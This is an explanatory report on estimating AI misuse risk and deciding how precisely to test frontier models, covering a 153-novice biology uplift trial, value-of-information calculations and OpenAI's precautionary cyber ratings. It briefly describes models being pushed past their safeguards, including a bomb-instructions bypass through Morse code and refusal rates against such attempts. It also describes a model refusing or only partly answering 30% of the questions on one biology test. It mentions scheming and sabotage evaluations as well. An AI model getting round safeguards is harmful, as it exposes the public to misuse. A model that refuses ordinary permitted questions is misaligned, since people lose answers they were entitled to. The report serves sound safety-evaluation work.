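The simulated experts' estimates for chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates for the other quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is about one-eleventh of what it should be. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed more closely with one another than the human experts did, so a developer who relied on them alone might think the risk was better known than it is.

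### How researchers checked the estimates

Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by altering 3 of the 12 probabilities he was to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. They also found that the simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the same AI's ability was estimated from a Cybench score and from a BountyBench score. These checks are useful for detecting carelessness and inconsistency, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They want to compare predictions with uplift studies and data on real attacks.

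One such comparison exists in biology. Before a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) predicted that 12% of participants would complete the main set of tasks without AI and 27% would do so with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasts were almost twice the actual rate for the group without AI and about five times the actual rate for the group with it. The trial's designers had assumed even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%.

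### A trial with 153 novices

That trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

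Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three. The ratio of success rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model that assumes AI's effects on different tasks are related. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

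There were other signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The leads at those 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. Participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and the novices' skill at using them. A developer that multiplied the trial's result by a separate elicitation factor for novices would count that skill twice.

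#### What the interval does to a risk estimate

The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is 3.5 times the lower end, 0.74, which is a spread of about 0.14 on the log scale used for the running example. Suppose a trial with novice hackers produced the same interval, and a developer estimated yearly harm with the model by multiplying the harm without it by this ratio. If the harm without the model had a spread of 0.70, the total spread would be 0.71, so a larger trial would barely narrow the developer's estimate.

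Uncertainty in the ratio is a much bigger problem when a developer wants to estimate added harm, because it must first subtract 1 from the ratio. If attacks without the model cause $10m of harm a year, a ratio of 1.42 means the model adds $4.2m. At the top of the interval it adds $16.2m, nearly four times as much, and at the bottom it reduces harm by $2.6m. The statistical model gives about a one in seven chance that AI provides no benefit on a typical task. The interval is narrow enough for an estimate of total harm but doesn't settle whether the model adds any.

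Using the same ratio for several steps also widens the range quickly. If an attack has three steps and the developer applies the ratio to each, the central estimate is 2.9 and the range runs from 0.4 to 18, a factor of 44. The trial's estimate for its three main tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying the ratios for separate tasks would count some of the benefit more than once. If a study has measured a whole sequence, its figure is better than a product of separate ratios.

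#### The age of the models

The interval also doesn't account for AI progress since the trial. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to them on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. All of these models are now more than a year old, and later ones may help novices much more. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and they also expect novices to get better at using AI. Repeating the same trial with ten times as many people would narrow the interval around 1.42, but wouldn't make it more relevant to a model released this year.

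### Ways to narrow the estimates

| Method | Inputs it suits | Cost | Speed | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Uplift | High | Months, and again for newer models | Differences between volunteers and attackers |
| Incident records | Attackers, harm, success without AI | Low if records exist | Fast for familiar attacks, years for new ones | Unreported attacks, changes since the records |
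| Expert panel | Any | Weeks of scarce experts' time | Weeks to months | Errors that the experts share |
| Simulated panel | Any | Low | Fast | The same, plus bias in the AI doing the estimating |

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time, in addition to the cost of the laboratory. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, or four and a half times as many in total as Hong and colleagues' trial had. Recording partial progress or choosing tasks that more people can finish would be a cheaper way to learn more from each participant. But partial progress is only useful if it predicts eventual success, and easier tasks may be less like the dangerous ones. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks instead of uplift studies because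 a trial's results apply to particular models and soon go out of date.

Incident records are the natural source for H. The formula for yearly harm uses the average loss per attack, which is harder to estimate than the median loss. Suppose losses are lognormal with a spread of 1, so that two thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the median. Records of 25 attacks would give the median with a spread of 0.2 but the average with a spread of nearly 0.4, because a few very large losses largely determine the average. The spread for the average is about the uncertainty assumed for H in the running example, and halving it would take around 100 records. If victims report mainly the largest attacks, more records would not correct the resulting bias.

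Records are less useful for harms that have never happened. If a type of attack did not occur in 20 years, its rate was probably below 0.15 per year, but that limit applies to a world without the new model. Murray and colleagues point out that even for common attacks, AI models and attack rates are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI ability. They suggest looking for effects too large to miss. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

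Expert panels can estimate any input, but adding experts improves accuracy little once shared errors dominate. Suppose each expert's estimate of A combines an individual error with a spread of 0.4 and a shared error with a spread of 0.3, perhaps because they have all read the same threat reports. One expert's estimate has a spread of 0.5. The average of nine has a spread of 0.33, and doubling the panel to 18 lowers it only to 0.31. Murray and colleagues' simulation uses one expert's answers at a time instead of an average, so a larger panel represents the range of expert opinion better but doesn't narrow it.

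A trial can also improve a panel's estimates of things the trial didn't measure. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cyber uplift studies begin. If the results showed that a panel had overestimated AI's effect by a factor of two, the developer would have a reason to adjust the panel's other estimates. One trial is weak evidence for such a correction, because the same experts could be wrong in the other direction on other questions. In the biology trial, the novices without AI did much better at growing cells than the designers had expected, but fewer of them than expected completed the full set of tasks.

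### Whether rough numbers do more harm than good

Many people would rather leave such figures out of a safety case. Goemans and colleagues worried that numbers would make the field look more rigorous than it is. For example, a reader who saw only the 58% average from the March 2025 results would not know that the experts had split into two groups with incompatible views of what the benchmark meant.

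But a release rule that leaves the numbers out still depends on assumptions about them. Suppose the developer in the running example releases any model that succeeds at no more than 2% of its test tasks. If it would accept at most $10m of harm a year, this rule makes sense only if A × E × H is no more than $500m. The developer has made a judgement about attackers, elicitation and harm without writing it down. An expert who expected 1,000 attempts a year could challenge an explicit estimate of 250, but the rule gives no estimate to challenge. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing detailed figures partly because experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

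This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a qualitative argument avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the numbers are good enough to base a decision on. Asking for numbers can also introduce errors. Every expert in the March workshop started from the same 25% baseline, so an error in that baseline would have affected all their answers. Some of them also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A developer that wants to release a model could also choose favourable values for inputs that outsiders can't check.

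Publishing the range and source of each input before the capability test would make that harder, as it does for a safety margin. Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute values, as with confidence figures, because an error that doubles the estimates for two scenarios does not change which is worse.

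## When more precision would change the decision

A more precise estimate of harm helps the developer only if it could change their decision. Decision analysts measure this usefulness as the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In the running example, the value of learning an input depends on the input's spread and on how close the expected harm is to the benefit of deploying the model. Even the test score can be worth measuring better if the two are close, but perfect knowledge of the roughest input may be worth very little if they are far apart.

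### Defining the value of information

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes two benefits of learning more: a more precise estimate, and a smaller chance of a wrong decision. The methods are well established in health economics, where analysts use them to decide whether another clinical study is worth its cost. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define three quantities:

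- The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every input exactly.
- The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one input exactly.
- The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study, such as 500 more test attempts.

Suppose the developer either deploys the model, which brings a benefit B and a harm R, or withholds it, which brings neither. With no further information, the best it can expect is

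V₀ = max(B − mean of R, 0)

and the three quantities are

EVPI = mean of max(B − R, 0) − V₀

EVPPI(X) = mean of max(B − mean of R given X, 0) − V₀

EVSI(y) = mean of max(B − mean of R given y, 0) − V₀

where X is an input and y is the result of a study. A study that informs only X can never be worth more than learning X exactly, and learning X exactly can never be worth more than learning everything.

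The variance shares from earlier are a special case of the ratio of EVPPI to EVPI. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) shows that this ratio equals the first-order Sobol index when the decision is simply to state an estimate and the penalty is the squared error. For R in dollars, that index was 17% for E and 1% for q. Those figures suit someone who has to report an estimate of R, but a developer choosing whether to deploy needs a different calculation.

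### What each input is worth

Suppose deploying the model for a year brings $60m in benefits. The mean harm, as before, is about $41.9m. The developer expects to gain $18.1m by deploying, so it deploys unless new information changes its decision.

Learning q exactly could change the developer's decision. Averaged over the other three inputs, the expected harm rises by about $18.8m for each percentage point of q. If q is above 3.2%, the expected harm exceeds $60m and the developer should withhold the model. At 4%, the expected harm is $75m, so withholding saves $15m. If q is below 3.2%, the developer deploys as planned and gains nothing from the measurement.

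| Input | Withhold if the true value is above | Chance of this | Average saving when it happens | Value of learning the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, measured success rate | 0.032 | 16% | $18m | $2.8m |
| A, attempted attacks a year | 455 | 19% | $33m | $6.4m |
| H, harm per success | $2.2m | 20% | $52m | $10.3m |
| E, elicitation factor | 5.6 | 19% | $75m | $14.0m |

Measuring any of the four inputs more precisely has a similar chance of changing the decision. More precision on E is worth five times as much as more precision on q, mainly because a bad surprise about E would be much larger.

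For lognormal inputs, the last column has an exact formula. If deploying is the default, the value of learning an input is

M × Φ(d₁) − B × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = (ln(M/B) + s²/2)/s

d₂ = d₁ − s

where M is the mean harm, s is the input's spread multiplied by 2.303 to convert it to natural logarithms, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For E, s is 1.151, d₁ is 0.263 and d₂ is −0.889. The value is 41.85 × 0.6036 − 60 × 0.1871, or $14.0m. Φ(d₂) is the chance that the developer changes its decision.

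Putting the total spread of R into the same formula gives a value of $22.1m for learning all four inputs. The four separate values add up to more, $33.5m, because they overlap. Once the developer has decided to withhold the model because E is high, learning that H is also high saves nothing more. Straub and colleagues warn that single-input values can add up to more than the EVPI for this reason, so a developer shouldn't use their sum to justify a research budget.

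Learning q helps the decision more than its share of the variance suggests. Learning it exactly removes about 1% of the variance of R in dollars but provides 13% of the value of learning everything.

### Distance from the threshold

The benefit of deployment matters as much as the spreads. In the next table the inputs stay the same and only the benefit changes.

| Benefit of deploying | Default | q | A | H | E | All four |
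|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Withhold | $0.002m | $0.09m | $0.45m | $1.1m | $3.1m |
| $41.9m, equal to mean harm | Either | $7.6m | $11.3m | $14.9m | $18.2m | $25.2m |
| $60m | Deploy | $2.8m | $6.4m | $10.3m | $14.0m | $22.1m |
| $400m | Deploy | About $5 | $0.01m | $0.25m | $1.2m | $7.2m |

When the benefit of release is $400m, learning the test score exactly is worth about $5. The developer would withhold the model only if the success rate were above 21%, and its current evidence leaves almost no chance of that. Even learning E exactly is worth only $1.2m, though E's spread hasn't changed. When the benefit equals the mean harm, learning any one of the inputs exactly is worth millions, and learning E is worth only 2.4 times as much as learning q.

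Straub and colleagues found the same pattern in structural engineering. They considered a component with a 0.74% chance of failure, whose owner can accept that risk or pay to replace the component. The owner should replace it if the chance of failure exceeds the cost of replacement divided by the cost of failure. With that threshold at 1%, close to the actual risk, the least important of four inputs accounted for 10% of the inputs' summed value of information. With the threshold at 0.1%, its share was 0.5%, because learning its value was very unlikely to reverse the decision to replace the component.

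A developer therefore needs to know roughly how far its mean harm is from the threshold before it decides how precisely to measure anything. This can be hard to judge in the running example, because the mean harm depends on the spreads of the inputs as well as their medians. If the spread of E were 0.62 instead of 0.5, the mean harm would reach the $60m threshold even with every median unchanged.

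The threshold also depends on the decision rule. Suppose a regulator allows deployment only if the chance of more than $100m of harm in a year is at most 10%. In the running example this chance is about 9%, so the model passes narrowly. Under this rule, learning q exactly would reverse the decision 32% of the time, twice as often as under the rule that compares expected harm with benefit.

### The value of more attempts

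A developer can't learn q exactly, but it can run more attempts. If s² is the variance that a sample is expected to remove, the formula gives the value of that sample for a benefit of $60m.

| Further attempts | Total attempts | Value of the further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 460 | $1.1m |
| 690 | 920 | $2.0m |
| 2,070 | 2,300 | $2.5m |
| No limit | No limit | $2.8m |

Increasing the sample size has diminishing returns in real studies too. *Using health technology assessment to set priority, inform target product profiles* calculated the value of studying a new medical technology's cost. In one scenario, increasing the sample from 10 to 100 raised the value by 93%, and doubling it to 200 added only 7%. In another scenario, where the decision was hardly in doubt, the value was close to zero at every sample size.

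The 690 further attempts would barely narrow the estimate of R, as an earlier section showed, yet here they are worth $2.0m. If each costs $10, like AISI's cyber runs, the total is $6,900. The developer should clearly run them. A stronger elicitation team that halved the spread of E would be worth more, about $11.5m, but its higher value doesn't make the cheap attempts a waste. (The next section deals with dividing a fixed budget.)

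This result holds only near the threshold, and it assumes that sampling error is the whole of the uncertainty in q.

### Screening before measuring

*Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) recommends calculating the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) before the expected value of sample information (EVSI), because the EVPPI is much simpler to compute and sets an upper limit on the EVSI. If learning an input exactly would be worth less than any study of it would cost, the study isn't worth designing. With a benefit of $400m, this check rules out further attempts, since a single attempt costs more than the $5 that learning the input exactly would be worth.

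Capability testers can screen models in a similar way, by giving them an easier test before the full one. If every model that could do the dangerous tasks would also pass the easier test, a model that fails it needs no further testing for now. OpenAI used such a screen for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its models' capabilities to safeguards, defines a "High" level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks of finding and exploiting flaws, carrying out whole attacks, and performing consistently. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary for High but not sufficient, because none of them includes a well-defended target. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, and OpenAI had rated them below High after reviewing those results with other evidence.

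Testers can also replace a difficult measurement with an upper limit. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions on one biology test, which made its score misleadingly low. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts such responses as correct. This may overstate the model's ability, but if the score is still below the threshold, testers don't have to find out how the model would have answered.

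Weak elicitation can be acceptable at this stage for the same reason. The early test has to set off an alarm before a model becomes dangerous, and the developer has to be ready to test thoroughly, or to pause, when the alarm goes off. The alarm level must allow for the gains from better elicitation and for how much the next model might improve before it is tested. Suppose the developer wants to act at a success rate of 3.2%, thinks full elicitation could multiply the measured rate by 10, and expects at most a threefold improvement between tests. It should then start full testing at about 0.1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 2,800 attempts without a success, so a screen that uses the dangerous tasks themselves may be expensive. Easier tasks give a usable signal from far fewer attempts because models solve them more often.

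The factor of 10 is the weak point of the argument, because the buffer-overflow result described earlier was larger, a factor of 14. Developers should therefore use at least the standard techniques, even in a screening test.

### When to stop testing

Jackson and colleagues' general stopping rule is to choose the sample size that maximises the value of the sample minus its cost. In the running example with a benefit of $60m, this means stopping at about 8,700 attempts if each costs $10, and at about 870 if each costs $1,000. Cutting the cost per attempt to a hundredth increases the best number of attempts only tenfold, because each further attempt adds less value than the one before.

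Testing also takes time. If the developer waits to deploy and the benefit is lost rather than postponed, each week of delay costs $0.35m in expected net gain, so a six-week delay to study E would cost $2.1m. If the study reduced the uncertainty in E to the floor of 0.3 suggested earlier, it would be worth $10.3m, which would justify the wait. With a benefit of $400m, one week of delay would cost $6.9m, almost six times the value of learning E exactly. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could instead deploy now, continue testing and withdraw the model if the results are bad.

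Developers should write down their stopping rule before testing starts. Suppose a developer tests a model in five equal batches, checks the score after each one, and clears the model as soon as the score is significantly below the threshold at the 5% level. If the model is exactly at the threshold, the developer will wrongly clear it more than 10% of the time, instead of 5%, because each check is another opportunity to get a low score by chance.

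Near a threshold, a small difference in score can change the decision. On CVE-Bench, the consistency benchmark in OpenAI's screen, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. If the 102 attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A threshold of 88% would still have separated the two models. More attempts would have been useful in that case, but not for a model that scored 40%.

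### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

When tests can't settle which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer can apply the stricter safeguards anyway. OpenAI has done this several times.

| Date | Model | Level | What OpenAI concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but treated as High |
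| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Passed all three benchmarks, so OpenAI couldn't rule out High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, later GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Strong preliminary results, so OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | The same | Critical, cybersecurity | Confirmed |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows why more test attempts would not have resolved the question of the model's biological risk. It describes the test scores as a lower limit on what the model could do, and its confidence intervals as covering only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. The uncertainty was about whether the model would show more capability with better elicitation or in the hands of a real novice. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have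 been "deeply irresponsible", even though OpenAI couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

#### What precaution saves

A precautionary option can reduce the need for measurement. Suppose the developer in the running example can deploy the model with safeguards that stop 80% of the harm but reduce the benefit from $60m to $45m. The expected net gain is $36.6m, about twice what it would be without safeguards. Learning q exactly is worth $0.17m instead of $2.8m, and learning E is worth $4.0m instead of $14.0m. The safeguards limit the damage if either input turns out to be high, so the developer has less to gain from measuring either one precisely.

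But the decision now depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stopped less than 36% of the harm, the developer would do better without them. Some of the effort saved on capability tests should therefore go into testing safeguards, which can be just as hard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 91.5% rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, so the refusal rate isn't the share of attacks that the safeguards would prevent. Getting an answer also isn't the same as defeating the whole system, because OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring.

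Precaution also protects people while testing continues. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of evaluations, the night before announcing it. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic applications for risky actions. Critical means, roughly, that a model can, without a person guiding it, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. Waiting for proof would have delayed the stricter controls by up to 25 days.

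New kinds of tests settled the matter. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so repeating it could not have shown any further improvement. OpenAI also worried that the training data had included some of the answers. It built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

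#### What precaution costs

Stronger safeguards can burden users and defenders as well as the developer. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks unrelated to security. Only a small group of testers initially received access for advanced cyber work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that he did not think it a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). If defenders lose access to a tool that attackers can replace with another model, the safeguards could increase harm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI tried to offset this in February by offering $10m in credits for defensive work.

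The rule for accepting these costs is the same as for Straub and colleagues' component. If safeguards cost $15m and would prevent $150m of harm from a model that has the dangerous capability, the developer should apply them whenever the chance that it has the capability exceeds 10%. "Cannot rule out" doesn't state a probability. Taken literally, it would apply to almost every frontier model, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI's three cyber benchmarks make the "cannot rule out" standard usable, because the doubt counts only after a model has passed all three.

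A precautionary rating can also remove the pressure to find out whether a model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI applied its July 2025 biology rating to GPT-5 and later models, again without definitive evidence that GPT-5 warranted it. If capabilities keep rising, the approach only postpones measurement. Six months after OpenAI stopped trying to prove that one model was below High in cybersecurity, it had to assess whether another was below Critical.

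Outsiders need to know what a rating leads to. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent classification as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review, noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had put in place the security controls that High requires, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. A developer that announces a rating but changes little has avoided the work of measurement without improving safety.

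### Harm that is hard to price

All these calculations put harm and benefit in dollars. Many people would object to doing that with deaths or the loss of control over critical infrastructure, and even those who accept it may disagree about the values by a factor of a thousand. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always feasible to quantify the loss from a decision. In those cases, they propose valuing information by how much it reduces the variance of an estimate, but a narrower estimate may not change the decision.

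Test scores are also hard to translate into consequences. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes months of work with a team at Anthropic on rules that would combine a model's levels of hacking, planning and social engineering. The team could not find thresholds it felt able to defend. Instead, it tested sabotage in realistic settings and gathered statistics on single interactions. It then simulated hundreds of thousands of these interactions to represent a year of deployment, and worked backwards to the thresholds. Duvenaud considers this a step in the right direction but not a full solution.

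A developer often doesn't need to put an exact price on harm if it can work out which prices would change its plan. In the running example, with the other inputs unchanged, it would withhold the model if harm per success were more than 1.43 times its estimate, because that would raise the mean harm above $60m. People who disagree about the right figure may still agree on whether it exceeds that threshold. If they don't, more test attempts won't settle their disagreement, and the developer should say that the decision depends on a value judgement.

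### Developers who would rather not know

Free information never makes the expected result worse for one person who bears all the consequences of a decision and can ignore whatever proves irrelevant, but a developer isn't in that position. If it received the whole $60m benefit but paid for only 10% of the harm, it would deploy unless the expected harm exceeded $600m. Learning E exactly would then be worth about $56,000 to it, compared with $14.0m if it bore all the harm. Knowing can also harm the developer, because a bad result may delay a launch, oblige it to tell regulators or become evidence in court.

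Some tests may never have been able to affect a release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities can override accurate results, and that the practical value of dangerous capability evaluations depends on whether they inform deployment decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. A test whose result cannot change any decision has no value of information, however precise it is, though it may still improve later tests.

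One remedy is to require developers to apply expensive safeguards until they show that the safeguards are unnecessary. This gives them a reason to test, but also a reason to test badly, since weak elicitation makes a model look safer. Outside evaluators reduce this second incentive, but they need access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how sharing details such as the design of the scaffolding makes outside evaluations more accurate but exposes more of a company's confidential information.

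### Risks outside the formula

A value-of-information calculation covers only the possibilities that someone has put into the model. The Singapore Consensus notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment, and gives the example of a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code.

An omitted risk can make precision more or less valuable. Suppose the developer in the running example has overlooked a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100bn disaster unrelated to the four inputs. This adds $10m to the expected harm, which brings it closer to the $60m benefit and raises the value of learning q from $2.8m to $4.9m. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds $100m, which alone exceeds the benefit. The developer should then withhold the model whatever the values of A, q, E and H, so learning any of them is worth nothing.

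No calculation can supply the missing probability, and a developer that guesses 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 will reach the opposite decision. But the developer can still work out how large an omitted risk would have to be to reverse its choice. The margin in this example is $18.1m a year, equivalent to a 1 in 5,500 annual chance of a $100bn disaster. If the developer can't confidently say that the omitted risks are smaller than this margin, an open-ended search for new routes to harm is likely to be more useful than a more precise test score.

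## Dividing a budget between capabilities and other inputs

A developer near its threshold may not be able to afford every kind of measurement that is worth more than it costs. If further work reduces each input's variance predictably, a short formula gives the best way to divide the budget. In the running example, it assigns about a quarter to test attempts and the rest to elicitation. The formula doesn't help with doubts about yes-or-no questions or with deciding how dangerous the test tasks should be. Researchers have proposed other methods for both.

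### The square-root rule

Let input i have variance fᵢ + aᵢ/nᵢ after nᵢ units of work that cost cᵢ each. A unit might be a test attempt, an expert interview or a record of a past attack. The floor fᵢ is the variance that no amount of this work removes, and aᵢ is the variance above the floor after a single unit. If the developer spends sᵢ = cᵢnᵢ on each input, the total variance is

V = Σ fᵢ + Σ aᵢcᵢ/sᵢ

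One more dollar on input i lowers V by about aᵢcᵢ/sᵢ². While this figure is higher for one input than for another, the developer can lower V by moving money towards the first. At the best split the figures are all equal, which means that

sᵢ is proportional to √(aᵢcᵢ)

and a total budget M achieves

V = Σ fᵢ + (Σ √(aᵢcᵢ))²/M

An input with four times the variance per unit therefore gets twice the money. An input whose units cost four times as much also gets twice the money, which buys half as many units. If R's sensitivity to an input is not 1, the developer multiplies that input's √(aᵢcᵢ) by the sensitivity.

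The rule is standard in simulation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) gives it for calculations that combine many fast, crude runs with a few slow, accurate ones. For a fixed total computing time, the number of runs of each kind should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of variance to computing time per run. Multiplying by the computing time per run gives the rule for spending. *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for computing failure probabilities* (2014) fixes the accuracy and minimises the computing time, and reaches the same proportions. The developer can therefore use the same shares whether it starts from a budget or from a target accuracy.

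### Spending $300,000 on the running example

The developer has $300,000 to test a new model, and each attempt costs $100. On a base-10 log scale, a success rate p measured over n attempts has a variance of about a/n, where a = (1 − p)/(5.3p) and 5.3 is the square of the natural logarithm of 10. For p = 0.02, a is 9.24.

An independent elicitation team costs $50,000, including its own trial runs. As before, the variance of E has a floor of 0.09 (a spread of 0.3), and using a single team adds 0.16. With n teams, the variance is 0.09 + 0.16/n.

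The two square roots are √(9.24 × 100) = 30.4 and √(0.16 × 50,000) = 89.4, so attempts should get 30.4/119.8, or 25% of the money. This split would pay for about 760 attempts and four and a half teams. The next table gives the results for whole numbers of teams, with the combined variance of A and H held at 0.25.

| Teams | Attempts | Cost | Variance of q | Variance of E | Spread of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
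| 1 | 230 | $73,000 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 2,500 | $300,000 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $300,000 | 0.005 | 0.170 | 0.652 |
| 3 | 1,500 | $300,000 | 0.006 | 0.143 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 1,000 | $300,000 | 0.009 | 0.130 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 500 | $300,000 | 0.018 | 0.122 | 0.625 |

With four teams, the two-in-three range for yearly harm runs from $2.4m to $42m. With one team and 2,500 attempts, it runs from $1.9m to $51m, which is only slightly narrower than the range the developer would get by spending $73,000.

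Small departures from the best split barely widen the spread. Four teams work as well as five. Even if the teams' variance were 0.04 instead of 0.16, the ideal share of the budget for attempts would rise only to 40%, and a developer that kept it at 25% would have a spread of 0.601 instead of 0.599.

The success rate has a larger effect. Attempts should get 52% of the budget when the rate is 0.2%, because successes are so rare, but only 5% when it is 50%. The developer doesn't know the rate beforehand, so it has to run a small pilot first and then divide the rest of the budget.

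#### What the floor changes

Extra spending doesn't lower the floors, so they don't affect how the budget should be divided. They do limit how much it can achieve. If the floor under E were 1 instead of 0.09, it would still be best to spend a quarter of the money on attempts, but four teams and 1,000 attempts would lower the spread of R only from 1.20 to 1.14.

Floors also limit which targets the developer can reach. In the running example, the variances that neither more attempts nor more teams can reduce add up to 0.34, so the spread can't fall below 0.583 however much the developer spends on either. Reaching 0.60 would cost about $720,000, and reaching 0.59 would cost about $1.8m. Getting below 0.583 would take another kind of work, such as gathering intelligence about attackers' methods, which might reduce the part of E that testing can't.

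The rule minimises variance, and whether a smaller variance is worth $300,000 still depends on how close the decision is to its threshold.

#### Bringing in the other inputs

So far the $300,000 has gone only to testing, as it probably would if the testing team controlled it. The spread of 0.4 for H came from 25 records of past attacks, so *a* is 4 per record. Each record costs $500 to collect and check, which makes √(4 × 500) equal to 44.7 and the best share of the budget for records 27%. With three teams, 700 attempts and 160 records, the spread of R falls to 0.52, a range of $3.0m to $33m. This reduction in spread is almost twice what the testing team could achieve alone, assuming the records are not biased towards large losses.

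Researchers who simulate factories or hospitals must also divide a budget between collecting data on the real system and running the simulation. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) allows the price of an observation to vary by input and includes a separate price per simulation run. According to the paper, collecting too much data leaves little money for simulations, while collecting too little leaves uncertainty that no number of runs can reduce. It aims to pick the best of several designs rather than to minimise a variance, and its solution is only approximate.

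#### Averaging teams or taking the best

The formula 0.16/n assumes that the teams' results are independent guesses whose average approaches the truth. This is a simplification, because elicitation is meant to find the most a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that measuring the frontier requires looking at best-case performance, meaning what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures.

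If the teams' results follow a bell curve on the log scale with a spread of 0.4, the better of two teams will typically reach 1.7 times the rate of an average team, and the best of four will reach 2.6 times that rate. A fifth team raises the best result by only another 13%. The best result of four teams also varies more than their average would, with a spread of 0.28 instead of 0.20. If the developer used the best result, the spread for R would be 0.654, still well below the 0.710 from a single team. The developer would also have to lower its median for E, because attackers would have less left to discover beyond the best team's result.

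Best-case testing may favour fewer, better attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that people can deal with refusals, CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure by hand in a few runs, but not across hundreds of tasks.

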